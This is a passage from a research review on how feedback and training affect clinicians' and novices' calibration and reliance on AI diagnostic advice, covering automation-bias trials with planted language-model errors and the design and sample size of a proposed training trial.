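Residents who got feedback were less confident overall, mostly about the diagnoses they got right. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed from 1.19 to 0.79 points. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made residents doubt later diagnoses, correct or not. They looked at right and wrong answers separately only after the main analysis had found nothing, so this pattern needs confirming. In an earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues, the same kind of feedback improved calibration, but the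 cases were easy, and a physician who is nearly always right can become better calibrated just by giving high ratings every time.

Feedback looked more useful in Staal, Katarya and colleagues' *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023). The researchers randomly divided Dutch medical students who were about to start hospital placements into three groups, which each diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback. Another learned after each X-ray whether they had been right, which the researchers call performance feedback although it is outcome feedback. The third group got the correct diagnosis and an explanation. All the students then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback, choosing from five options.

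| Feedback during practice | Accuracy on new X-rays | Average confidence, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 6.4 |

If a rating of 6.4 means 64%, average confidence nearly matched accuracy in both groups that got feedback, while the group without it was about 8 points overconfident. But the match improved mostly because accuracy rose by 16 points or more, while confidence rose by only 6 or 7. These students may have learned to read X-rays without learning anything about when to doubt themselves. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish better X-ray reading from better self-assessment.

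The study measured calibration with R², which shows how closely confidence rises and falls with accuracy, but not whether the two match. A group that was overconfident by 30 points on every X-ray could still get a perfect R². With feedback, R² rose on easy X-rays and stayed near zero on difficult ones, although the test included only two difficult X-rays.

### Learning caution from an AI

Hegeman and colleagues instead used an AI that attaches a probability to each image. Seeing the AI's probability for each case might help learners judge their own confidence more accurately.

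They recruited 300 US adults online and showed them microscope images of white blood cells. The task was to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that is a sign of cancer when there are too many of them. Participants studied 40 labelled examples and then went through three phases:

1. They judged 100 cells and saw the true type after each.
2. They judged another 100 cells and saw an AI's prediction after each, but not the true type.
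3. They judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback, for a chance of a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score.

All the predictions came from the same neural network, which was about 94% accurate. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to each of three ways of displaying them. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because it had been trained on human annotators' averaged probability judgements and reproduced their level of doubt. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched the network's accuracy much better and were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four in five cells. The third group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

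The table compares the first phase with the third, leaving out repeated images. Lower calibration error and higher resolution are better.

| Display in practice | Calibration error | Resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% |
| Category only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% |

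Only the people who saw the cautious display became better calibrated, and their change differed clearly from that of each other group. Their expected calibration error also fell, from about 21 points to 16. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. Resolution rose a little in the cautious-display group, but not clearly more than in the others.

People learned more from the original display, despite its worse calibration, because it happened to show a level of doubt closer to what the novices' own skill justified. A model that is right 94% of the time has to be nearly certain about most cells for its probabilities to be accurate. A novice who is right 70% of the time and copies that certainty will be badly overconfident.

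The experiment also fits the older findings on outcome feedback. All the participants had seen the true type of 100 cells, and after every 50 judgements they learned the chance of the bonus they would have earned. Two of the three groups were still just as poorly calibrated in the final test. But everyone got this feedback, so the experiment can't show exactly how much it contributed.

### How far from 50% should an answer be?

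To find out whether people's answers were too extreme or too cautious, Hegeman and colleagues used a linear-in-log-odds model. The log-odds of a probability p are

log-odds(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and they grow without limit as p approaches 0 or 100%. The model draws a straight line between what people said and what was true:

log-odds(actual share of blasts) = α × log-odds(stated probability) + β

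A perfectly calibrated person has α = 1 and β = 0. If α is below 1, the person's answers are too close to 0% or 100%. If α is above 1, they are too close to 50%. A positive β means the person's estimates are generally too low, and a negative β means they are generally too high.

With the cautious display, the average α rose from 0.291 to 0.547. In the other groups, it started at about the same level and hardly changed, ending at 0.276 with the recalibrated display and 0.333 with categories only. The next table converts the two values for the cautious display into percentages, with β set to zero.

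| Stated probability of a blast | Actual share of blasts if α = 0.291 | Actual share of blasts if α = 0.547 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 17% |
| 60% | 53% | 56% |
| 70% | 56% | 61% |
| 90% | 65% | 77% |
| 99% | 79% | 93% |

Before seeing the AI, a typical participant who said 90% was right about 65% of the time. Afterwards, they were right 77% of the time, still far below 90%. The first row would be the most worrying in a clinic, because if a reader refers patients only when the chance of cancer is above 5%, an estimate of 5% that really means 30% will lead to missed cancers. The exact figures wouldn't apply in a clinic, because half the cells in the experiment were blasts.

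A rise in α can occur because people give less extreme answers with the same skill, or because they become skilled enough to justify the extreme answers they were already giving. Here it occurred mostly because answers became less extreme. In the first phase, almost half of all answers were either at most 10% or at least 90%, and this share fell to under 40% in the group with the cautious display.

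Participants evidently picked up the AI's general level of caution without learning which cells to be unsure about. If someone pulls every answer towards 50% by the same rule, a statistician can reverse the rule and recover the old answers. Hegeman and colleagues corrected everyone's answers in this way. The corrected answers were only barely more informative after practice than before, and the gain was no larger in the groups that had seen probabilities. This was an exploratory comparison of graphs, not a statistical test, but it agrees with the results for accuracy and resolution.

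That kind of learning helps only people who start out overconfident. A cautious display could worsen calibration for the underconfident residents in Helm and colleagues' study. Hegeman and colleagues suggest adjusting the display to each learner. They also say that anyone who alters a model's probabilities for teaching should disclose the change and keep the accurate probabilities available.

Using one display for both teaching and diagnosis poses another problem. Hegeman and colleagues cite research in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more certain than it should have, because they followed it more. The final test also came in the same session, so we don't know whether the novices' new caution lasted until the next day.

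### Does an AI's confidence rub off?

In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an AI's confidence seems to have influenced people in the opposite direction. The 270 participants, also US adults recruited online, read short profiles and guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 profiles alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and always rated their confidence in their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of its profiles, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Without its help, participants were right 64% of the time.

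During the middle stage, participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and some of the change remained after the AI was removed. The shift did not detectably depend on whether the AI advised them, decided jointly with them or made the decision while they watched. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so for them, moving closer to the AI meant becoming more overconfident. Across participants, the weak initial correlation between confidence and accuracy (0.17) was no longer detectable in the later stages.

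Half of the participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and their confidence drifted less toward the AI's. Once they were working alone again, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Outcome feedback may therefore help people keep a realistic view of themselves while they work with a more confident AI, even if it does little to improve calibration.

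No group did all 120 profiles without an AI, which weakens the evidence that the AI caused the drift. People may feel surer just from doing the same task 40 or 80 times. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who were initially more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice alone wouldn't explain. But people with unusually high ratings in one round tend to give lower ratings in the next anyway. Hegeman and colleagues' experiment did randomise what people saw, but it only partly supports the idea that an AI's confidence changes people's own. Novices became more cautious after seeing a cautious AI, but those who saw a very certain AI did not become more certain, perhaps because they were already giving so many extreme answers that they had little room to.

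Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, average confidence differed from the AI's average by about 8 points for their own first answers and 3 points for their final answers. Moving closer to the AI's confidence may be reasonable. Someone who adopts the answer of a well-calibrated AI has good reason to adopt its confidence too, as long as they don't carry that confidence over to the next case they handle alone.

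### Does better self-knowledge lead to better reliance?

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in three studies using the same income task. In the first, 94 people who had received no training worked with an AI. Those whose confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy less closely were also more likely to end up wrong, whether the AI was right or wrong. This is only a correlation, and people who are bad at the task will tend to do badly on all of these measures.

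The second study compared three ways to improve calibration without AI. Some of the 241 participants had to think of reasons their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. Others could bet coins on each answer. A third group did 20 extra cases, saw the correct answer after each, and then got a summary of their accuracy, average confidence and calibration. Thinking of reasons and getting feedback both improved calibration compared with no training, while betting didn't. Thinking of reasons was also the most demanding method. Untrained participants were worse calibrated than the two groups that improved, but they thought their own confidence was more appropriate than those groups thought theirs was.

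The feedback combined outcome and performance feedback, so the study can't show which of them helped. After each case, the screen also labelled a confident wrong answer "over-confident" and a hesitant right one "under-confident". This is questionable because, if 80% counts as confident, a perfectly calibrated person would be labelled overconfident after one in five of their 80% answers.

In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that was 75% accurate and displayed its confidence. About half had the feedback session first, and their confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy better than the other participants' did. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer given with more confidence. They were also less likely to end up wrong when the AI was right, which Ma and colleagues describe as less under-reliance, but they were no less likely to end up wrong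 when the AI was wrong.

The trained group's lower under-reliance may have little to do with how it used the AI's advice. It got 78% of its first answers right, significantly more than the untrained group, perhaps because it had 20 more cases of practice with the correct answers. People who start with more right answers will end with fewer wrong ones even if they use the advice in the same way as everyone else. Accuracy on the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed is a fairer test, and the two groups did not differ significantly on those cases.

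Siding with the more confident party also has a drawback. Trained participants made more errors than untrained ones when the AI was confidently wrong, or right but unsure. A dermatologist who followed that rule would have been badly misled in Lynch's test, where GPT-6 Astra diagnosed a melanoma as basal cell carcinoma with 95% confidence.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He and colleagues used a tutorial to correct people who overestimated their own ability. Ma and colleagues object that the tutorial dealt mainly with people's views of their overall ability, whereas people decide whether to accept advice case by case. A dermatologist may know that she diagnoses 75% of difficult lesions correctly without knowing which ones she gets wrong. Kuhn and colleagues' residents and the blood-cell novices similarly became more cautious but no better at knowing when caution was needed.

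### Learning what a model's confidence means

People seem to learn more easily from outcome feedback when they are judging a model's confidence rather than their own. In Li and Steyvers' coloured-dots experiment, participants saw the AI's confidence, judged whether its answer was right, and then found out whether it was. They did not rate their own confidence, so the results concern only calibration about the model.

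The AI was right exactly half the time in every group, so participants could do better than chance only by using its confidence. The best strategy was to trust answers rated above 50% when the AI's confidence was standard, above 75% when it was overconfident, and above 25% when it was underconfident. When its confidence was reversed, the best strategy was to trust only answers rated below 50%.

Li and Steyvers estimate that participants initially expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. In the early trials, those with the overconfident AI were misled by its high ratings and accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers but 92% of its right ones, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. The group with standard confidence ended with almost the same acceptance rate for wrong answers, which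 fell from 48% to 18%. Participants with the underconfident AI similarly learned to trust answers it gave with low confidence.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Participants went from accepting 68% of wrong answers to 35%, and from accepting 51% of right answers to 73%, but 44% of them failed to learn the reversal. Li and Steyvers described each person's beliefs with the same log-odds equation, this time linking the AI's stated confidence to how accurate the person thought it was. Successful learners ended with a strongly negative slope (−2.15), so they thought the AI was less accurate when its stated confidence was higher. Those who failed ended with a slope of about zero. They had stopped taking high confidence as a sign of accuracy, but hadn't realised that it was a sign of error. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% of people failed to learn.

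Outcome feedback does little to help people match their confidence in themselves to their accuracy. One likely reason it worked here is that the task was simpler. Participants had to find a cut-off on a scale they could see, and each outcome helped them locate it. They never had to say whether an answer had a 70% or a 90% chance of being right. The AI's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly.

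Skin-lesion models give a reader less useful confidence scores. The network in Maron and colleagues' study at least gave higher scores when it was right, so a dermatologist could probably learn something from them with practice. The general-purpose models tested on patients' own photographs gave their leading diagnosis nearly the same confidence in every case, so a reader who practiced on 50 cases with one of them could learn at most to ignore its scores.

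## Do longer courses in AI protect physicians from wrong advice?

Short introductions to a model give people little practice in doubting it. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan tested physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and they still did worse when a language model's advice contained errors. Because everyone in the experiment had taken the course, it can't show how the course affected their performance.

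### Trained physicians and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported the experiment in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint that *NEJM AI* published in 2026. The 44 physicians had learned what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose whether to consult a recommendation from GPT-4o, and they could also use their usual reference sources.

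The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the planned errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

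A second registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose a leading diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three reviewers graded the answers without knowing which physicians had received the errors.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
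|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the simple gaps between the averages.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the three cases with flawed advice. Physicians given that advice would then have gotten about 62% of the leading diagnoses right, so they often reached the correct diagnosis despite the error. Some may not have seen the error, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

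The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Physicians without the course might have lost 25 points instead of 14, or they might have lost 14 as well. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) accurately cites the trial as showing that AI-literacy training "did not eliminate" automation bias, but this doesn't mean the course had no effect.

### Did training explain the benefit of GPT-4o?

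The group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 60 AI-trained physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4o. Those without it could use any other resource, such as PubMed or Google with its AI summaries turned off. Among the 58 who finished, the average reasoning score was 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

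The paper concludes that this result highlights the "critical need for AI education". LUMS similarly says in a statement about the trial that access to AI is not enough without training in how to evaluate its output. But both groups had the training and only one had GPT-4o, so the 27.5 points measure how much access helped trained physicians. Untrained physicians might have gained just as much from it.

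A US trial offers an imperfect substitute for the missing comparison. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve scores among 50 physicians, who were not required to take an AI course. The difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites this result, but adds that other recent work suggests stronger benefits when physicians also get AI-literacy training.

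| | Earlier trial in Pakistan | Goh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI course | Everyone | Not required |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Time for up to six cases | 75 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Score without the model | 42.6% (mean) | 74% (median) |
| Score with the model | 71.4% (mean) | 76% (median) |

The US physicians scored about as well without AI as the Pakistani physicians did with it, so they had much less to gain. Different cases, graders or clinical backgrounds could explain this, and the models also differed. These two trials cannot show how much of the contrast is due to the course.

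A comparison within the US trial is fairer, though it concerns experience instead of training. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 5 points (confidence interval −7 to 16) among physicians who used ChatGPT more than once a month and lowered them by half a point (−8 to 7) among those who used it less. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The design of the tool may also matter. In a study of 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a custom system in which the clinician and the AI made separate assessments and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians diagnosed better with the system than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

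In both the Pakistani and US trials, the language model alone scored higher than the physicians who could consult it, by 11.5 points in Pakistan. LUMS reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and context that the AI missed. So trained physicians corrected some of the model's mistakes, but on average they would have scored higher by copying it. A course that only made them more suspicious of the AI could have widened the gap.

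Differences in prompts may also account for part of the gap. Goh and colleagues tested the model alone with a prompt they had written and refined, whereas the physicians in their trial had to write their own. They suggest that training in prompting might help. Such training would teach physicians to get good advice from a model, which is a different skill from recognising bad advice.

### Is this a problem with AI or with wrong information?

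In a reply to the trial with planted errors, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wrote that the effect of those errors resembles the known effect of any inaccurate information on diagnosis. If they are right, the same errors in a colleague's note might have harmed diagnosis as much, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for the result.

The trial can't show whether wrong advice has a different effect when it comes from AI, because no group received the same errors from a human source. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with right or wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes the experiment as showing that physicians at different levels of expertise are susceptible to wrong advice, but not that AI has a special effect in every setting. In Vodrahalli and colleagues'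 study, the label made little difference to how often dermatologists changed their answers.

Language models could still be more persuasive than other sources because they write so fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Zwaan and colleagues' objection is therefore reasonable. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may harm the patient whatever its source, so the objection matters more for deciding what to teach than for judging the risk to patients. If any plausible suggestion can mislead physicians, they may need practice in checking suggestions in general more than lessons on how language models work.

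The comparison with error-free advice raises another doubt. Suppose that 55 out of 100 physicians would diagnose a case correctly alone, and 85 would do so with right advice. If all 100 ignored wrong advice, 55 would still be right. That is 30 fewer than with right advice, but only because the physicians lacked the help that right advice gives, since the error misled nobody.

This loss of help could be large. In the earlier trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points per case. Losing that much on three cases out of six would lower the average by about 14 points, which is the fall that Qazi and colleagues later observed. The match may be a coincidence, since scores with GPT-4o were about 13 points higher in the later trial, which suggests that the cases or the physicians differed. Some physicians probably followed the errors. But the trial had no group without AI and didn't record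 each physician's answer before they saw the advice, so it can't show how many gave up a correct diagnosis and gives no RSR.

### Can a signal on each case help trained physicians?

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tested whether the display could help. All 72 physicians had AI training and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. The researchers randomly assigned some of the physicians to see a "nudge" that combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with a confidence rating for each case's recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour.

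According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the colours show the average confidence rating that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) give the recommendation.

| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
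| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This trial offers better evidence than the other two about how to protect physicians, because the researchers randomised the protection itself. The higher scores also show that the course had left room for improvement.

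The nudge probably helped because it showed physicians which cases to check, which a general warning can't do. Such warnings did not work in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026), a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students and three written cases. However, Qazi and colleagues tested the reminder and the colours together, so the reminder may explain some of the benefit. The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether red signals also made physicians reject some good recommendations.

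The signal may work less well on a model's own mistakes. The models that rate a recommendation have a good chance of detecting an error that researchers planted, because they would not have produced it themselves. But if the mistake is ChatGPT's own, a model of the same version may make the same mistake and rate the recommendation highly. The other two models could detect it, unless they make it too.

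### Has anyone randomised the course itself?

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned some physicians to a long AI course and others to none, then tested them with wrong advice. In the closest trial, *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 192 doctors in China to only five minutes of training in either ChatGPT or searching the medical literature. The doctors answered questions about childhood asthma before and after, and 186 completed both rounds.

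In the second round, doctors trained in ChatGPT could use GPT-4 and the national asthma guideline. The others had the same guideline and an ordinary internet search. Both groups started with average scores of about 50 out of 100, and the ChatGPT group finished at 72 and the other at 50. Only the ChatGPT group had the model, so the 22-point gap could come entirely from its answers rather than from the five minutes of training. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial did not test whether doctors could resist bad advice.

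The training may have had more effect on habits. Two weeks later, 62% of the ChatGPT group were using the model, up from 6.3% before the trial, while only 4.3% of the other group were using it. But the ChatGPT group had also just used the model successfully on a test with cash prizes, which may have encouraged them as much as the lesson did. More use helps only if doctors can also tell when the model is wrong.

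Two studies from outside medicine, neither of which tested physicians, give mixed evidence. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how school students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice from ChatGPT.

### How written cases differ from skin images

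In the Pakistani and US trials, physicians diagnosed patients from text. According to the registration of the nudge trial, each case includes the patient's main complaint, history, examination findings and first laboratory results. Someone else has already examined the patient and chosen what to record. Goh and colleagues replaced terms that would give away the diagnosis, changing "livedo reticularis" to "purple, red, lacy rash". That makes the diagnosis harder, but the physician still doesn't have to notice the rash or decide whether its pattern is lacy.

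Readers looking at a dermoscopic image have to find the important features unaided, and a course on language models will not help them notice a grey patch they have overlooked. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging study that also used written descriptions, lists the lack of actual images as a limitation. Even the CORA dermatology study used written questions.

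The advice also differs. A language model's recommendation can include reasons, which a physician can compare with the case or look up. A skin-lesion model may give only a diagnosis and a probability, which the physician has to check against the image. Writing prompts, a large part of what the Pakistani physicians practised, doesn't help with a model that accepts only a photograph. Learning to evaluate output critically should be more useful, but evaluating output about skin images depends heavily on knowing dermatology.

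Clinicians reading skin images may also spend far less time on each case. Physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial took about ten minutes per case, long enough to consult a reference and reconsider. Those in Tschandl and colleagues' study averaged less than five seconds per answer when shown the AI's probabilities.

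## How could a study show that the training itself made the difference?

To find out whether training works, researchers need to train some readers and not others, then test everyone in the same way. Comparing three groups would answer most of the question. All three read the same instructions, which state the model's accuracy. The first group gets no practice. The second does 20 practice cases with the model's advice but never learns the correct diagnoses. The third does the same 20 cases with the same advice and sees the correct diagnosis after each. All three groups are then scored on the same new cases, with the model's advice but no feedback.

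| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Practice without feedback against no practice | The effect of getting used to the task and the model's advice |
| Practice with feedback against practice without it | The effect of seeing the correct diagnoses |
| Practice with feedback against no practice | The two effects combined |

The group without practice would start the scored cases less tired than the others. Researchers can even out the difference by giving that group an unrelated task of the same length, as Stone and Opel did with their untrained students.

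Random assignment matters even when the groups come from the same place. Jones and colleagues ran one experiment with feedback and a later one without it. Both used psychology students at the same university, but the later students might have been less motivated or viewed AI differently. The researchers therefore ran a third experiment, in which they assigned feedback at random, and it confirmed the earlier pattern.

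In a small trial, chance can still put most of the experts in one group. Fogliato and colleagues reduced this risk by balancing their two groups of veterinary radiologists on years of experience and on previous work labelling images for AI.

### Did readers learn the disease or the model?

Practice with feedback can teach clinicians both to diagnose skin disease and to judge the AI's advice, so the trial also needs a test without AI. If the feedback group rejects more wrong advice and is also more accurate without AI, at least part of its advantage probably comes from knowing the disease better.

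Readers in this design diagnose each case alone before the advice appears, but they may take less care over an answer they can revise. The FDA similarly warns in its 2022 guidance on radiology software that readers might report too few abnormalities in the unaided reading, making the software look more helpful than it is. It suggests withholding the advice on a random fraction of cases and telling readers only after they have answered. In a test of 80 skin lesions, researchers could withhold the advice on 20, chosen separately for each reader, so that readers couldn't count on being able to revise an answer.

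Judging by Nervil and colleagues' trial, 20 practice cases are unlikely to teach much general dermatology. But a reader who is shown the correct diagnosis for three melanomas that the model missed might learn to recognise that kind of melanoma. The unaided cases therefore need to include the kinds of lesion that the model gets wrong.

A study could test this more directly by adding a fourth group, whose readers would see the same 20 practice lesions and correct diagnoses but not the model's advice. They would have the same chance to learn dermatology as the feedback group, so any advantage the feedback group had would have to come from its experience with the model.

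### Does the effect last?

A test given on the day of training can't show whether the training will still help a month later. The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* has this limitation. Gains can fade quickly, and the students in Roads and colleagues' study lost part of theirs within two weeks.

The FDA agrees with its advisers that inadequate user training poses a risk with skin-lesion devices for physicians trained in skin cancer. In its final order on these devices, the Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026), the agency also acknowledges that users' accuracy with a device may change over time or differ from the results of studies on stored cases. The order requires manufacturers to collect data after a device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough.

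Researchers running a training trial could retest readers on new lesions after four weeks or more. Half of each group would take set A first and the other half set B, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets wouldn't skew the comparison. The researchers would have to withhold all scores until after the second test, because a score report is itself performance feedback. They would also need to recruit extra readers, since some won't return.

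### Keeping feedback out of the scored cases

Feedback during the scored cases would train the groups that were supposed to receive no training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, separated practice from testing in an online experiment in which 1,664 adults judged whether portraits were real photographs or AI-generated. Participants did four practice trials and immediately learned whether each answer was right. They then judged 20 new portraits without feedback and saw a score report only at the end.

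The researchers also kept the practice faces out of the test. Each face existed in three versions, a real photograph and two AI-generated copies. If any version appeared in a participant's practice trials, the software excluded all three from that participant's scored trials. A dermatology study similarly needs to exclude all images of any patient a reader saw in practice, because a reader who has learned that one mole on a patient's back is harmless may recognise the mole beside it or a later photograph of the same mole.

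Participants in Kim and Kim's experiment averaged 85% correct, but the experiment can't show whether practice helped, because everyone had it. Kim and Kim used the practice only to make sure people understood the task. They could have measured its effect with the same procedure by randomly assigning participants to practice or no practice.

### When practice is easier than the test

Training can appear to fail because the practice cases were too easy. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students discussed four questions with an AI and got feedback after each. They had felt sure of their answers to these questions, with an average confidence of 91%. Some students had an AI that was wrong every time, and when it disagreed with them, the share who accepted its answer fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. On the fifth question, where average confidence was only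 21%, the share rose to 61%. The researchers think students were probably easier to persuade when they were unsure. Likewise, a dermatologist who learns to reject bad advice about obvious moles may still accept it about a doubtful one.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes a way to avoid this problem. Experts had rated how typical each blood cell looked, and the researchers used these ratings to sort the images into five levels of difficulty. They then chose images so that every phase had the same mix of levels. For skin lesions, researchers could base the levels on the share of earlier readers who diagnosed each lesion correctly.

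The practice cases should also contain about the same share of wrong advice as the test. Readers will learn to trust the model too much if it is right on all 20, or to ignore it if it is wrong on ten.

Case order can matter for the same reason. A reader who sees three bad suggestions in the first five cases may distrust the model from then on. The FDA recommends randomising readers, cases and reading conditions. Giving each reader a separate random order would spread early bad suggestions across all three groups. With one fixed order, every reader would see the same early suggestions, which could exaggerate or hide the effect of training.

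### Does the second look matter?

The second look at each case makes it hard to measure the benefit of the advice itself, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge about their CORA study. This is a smaller problem for measuring the benefit of training, because all three groups get a second look.

The result could still mislead if practice makes readers more willing to reconsider in general. To check, researchers could let readers answer a second time on some of the 20 cases where the AI's advice is withheld. If the practised readers also change more answers on those cases, they have learned to reconsider their answers, which may be useful but has little to do with judging the model.

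Asking for an unaided answer first also suits some devices better than others. The FDA's guidance recommends that the reading order match how clinicians will use the device. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines software for doctors who aren't trained in skin cancer as a "second-read device", which they use after identifying a suspicious lesion. In a trial of this software, doctors should therefore give their own answer first.

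### What guidance on imaging studies says about preparing readers

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommends that reader studies include training on how the device works, how to take part in the study and how to use the rating scale, especially if readers don't use such a scale in their ordinary work. It also recommends that readers practise by rating a representative set of normal and abnormal cases that are not in the test. The FDA gives this advice because untrained readers may produce incorrect or uninterpretable results. The recommendations are not binding and concern radiology, but all of them would work for skin images too.

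The guidance does not specify how many practice cases readers need or whether they should see the correct answers. The three-group trial would test both.

A group with no practice would go against the FDA's advice, and its readers might misuse the confidence scale on the first few cases. Researchers could let everyone try the scale on a few general-knowledge questions first. Any difference between the practice and no-practice groups would then reflect learning the screen less and experience with the lesions and the model more.

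### How many readers would it take?

The sample size depends mostly on how often readers have a chance to resist wrong advice. Suppose that untrained readers have an RSR of 65%, about the figure in the CORA study, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 80%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is

decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two RSRs. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This gives

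7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 135 decisions per group

Only decisions used to calculate RSR count towards the 135, and the CORA study produced about one such decision per physician. At that rate, a trial would need about 130 physicians in each group.

Each reader can contribute more decisions if the test includes more wrong advice. However, six decisions by one person carry less information than six by different people, because a stubborn reader will tend to reject all the wrong advice and a trusting one will tend to accept it. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the number of decisions by

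1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of relevant decisions per reader and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same reader. With six decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5. The trial then needs about 203 decisions per group, which 34 readers can provide. The three groups would need 102 readers in total.

In the CORA study, physicians were right at first in about half of the decisions where the AI was wrong. If the same holds here, a reader needs about 12 cases with wrong advice to produce six in which their first answer was right.

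| Relevant decisions per reader | Cases with wrong advice | Readers per group if ρ = 0.1 | Readers per group if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 135 | 135 |
| 3 | 6 | 54 | 72 |
| 6 | 12 | 34 | 56 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 | 48 |

The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot study, and the last column shows the effect of a wrong guess. The figures also assume that researchers choose one main comparison in advance. To test all three comparisons while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, they would need about 45 readers per group instead of 34. If the study has a delayed test and one reader in five misses it, they would need to recruit 43 per group instead of 34.

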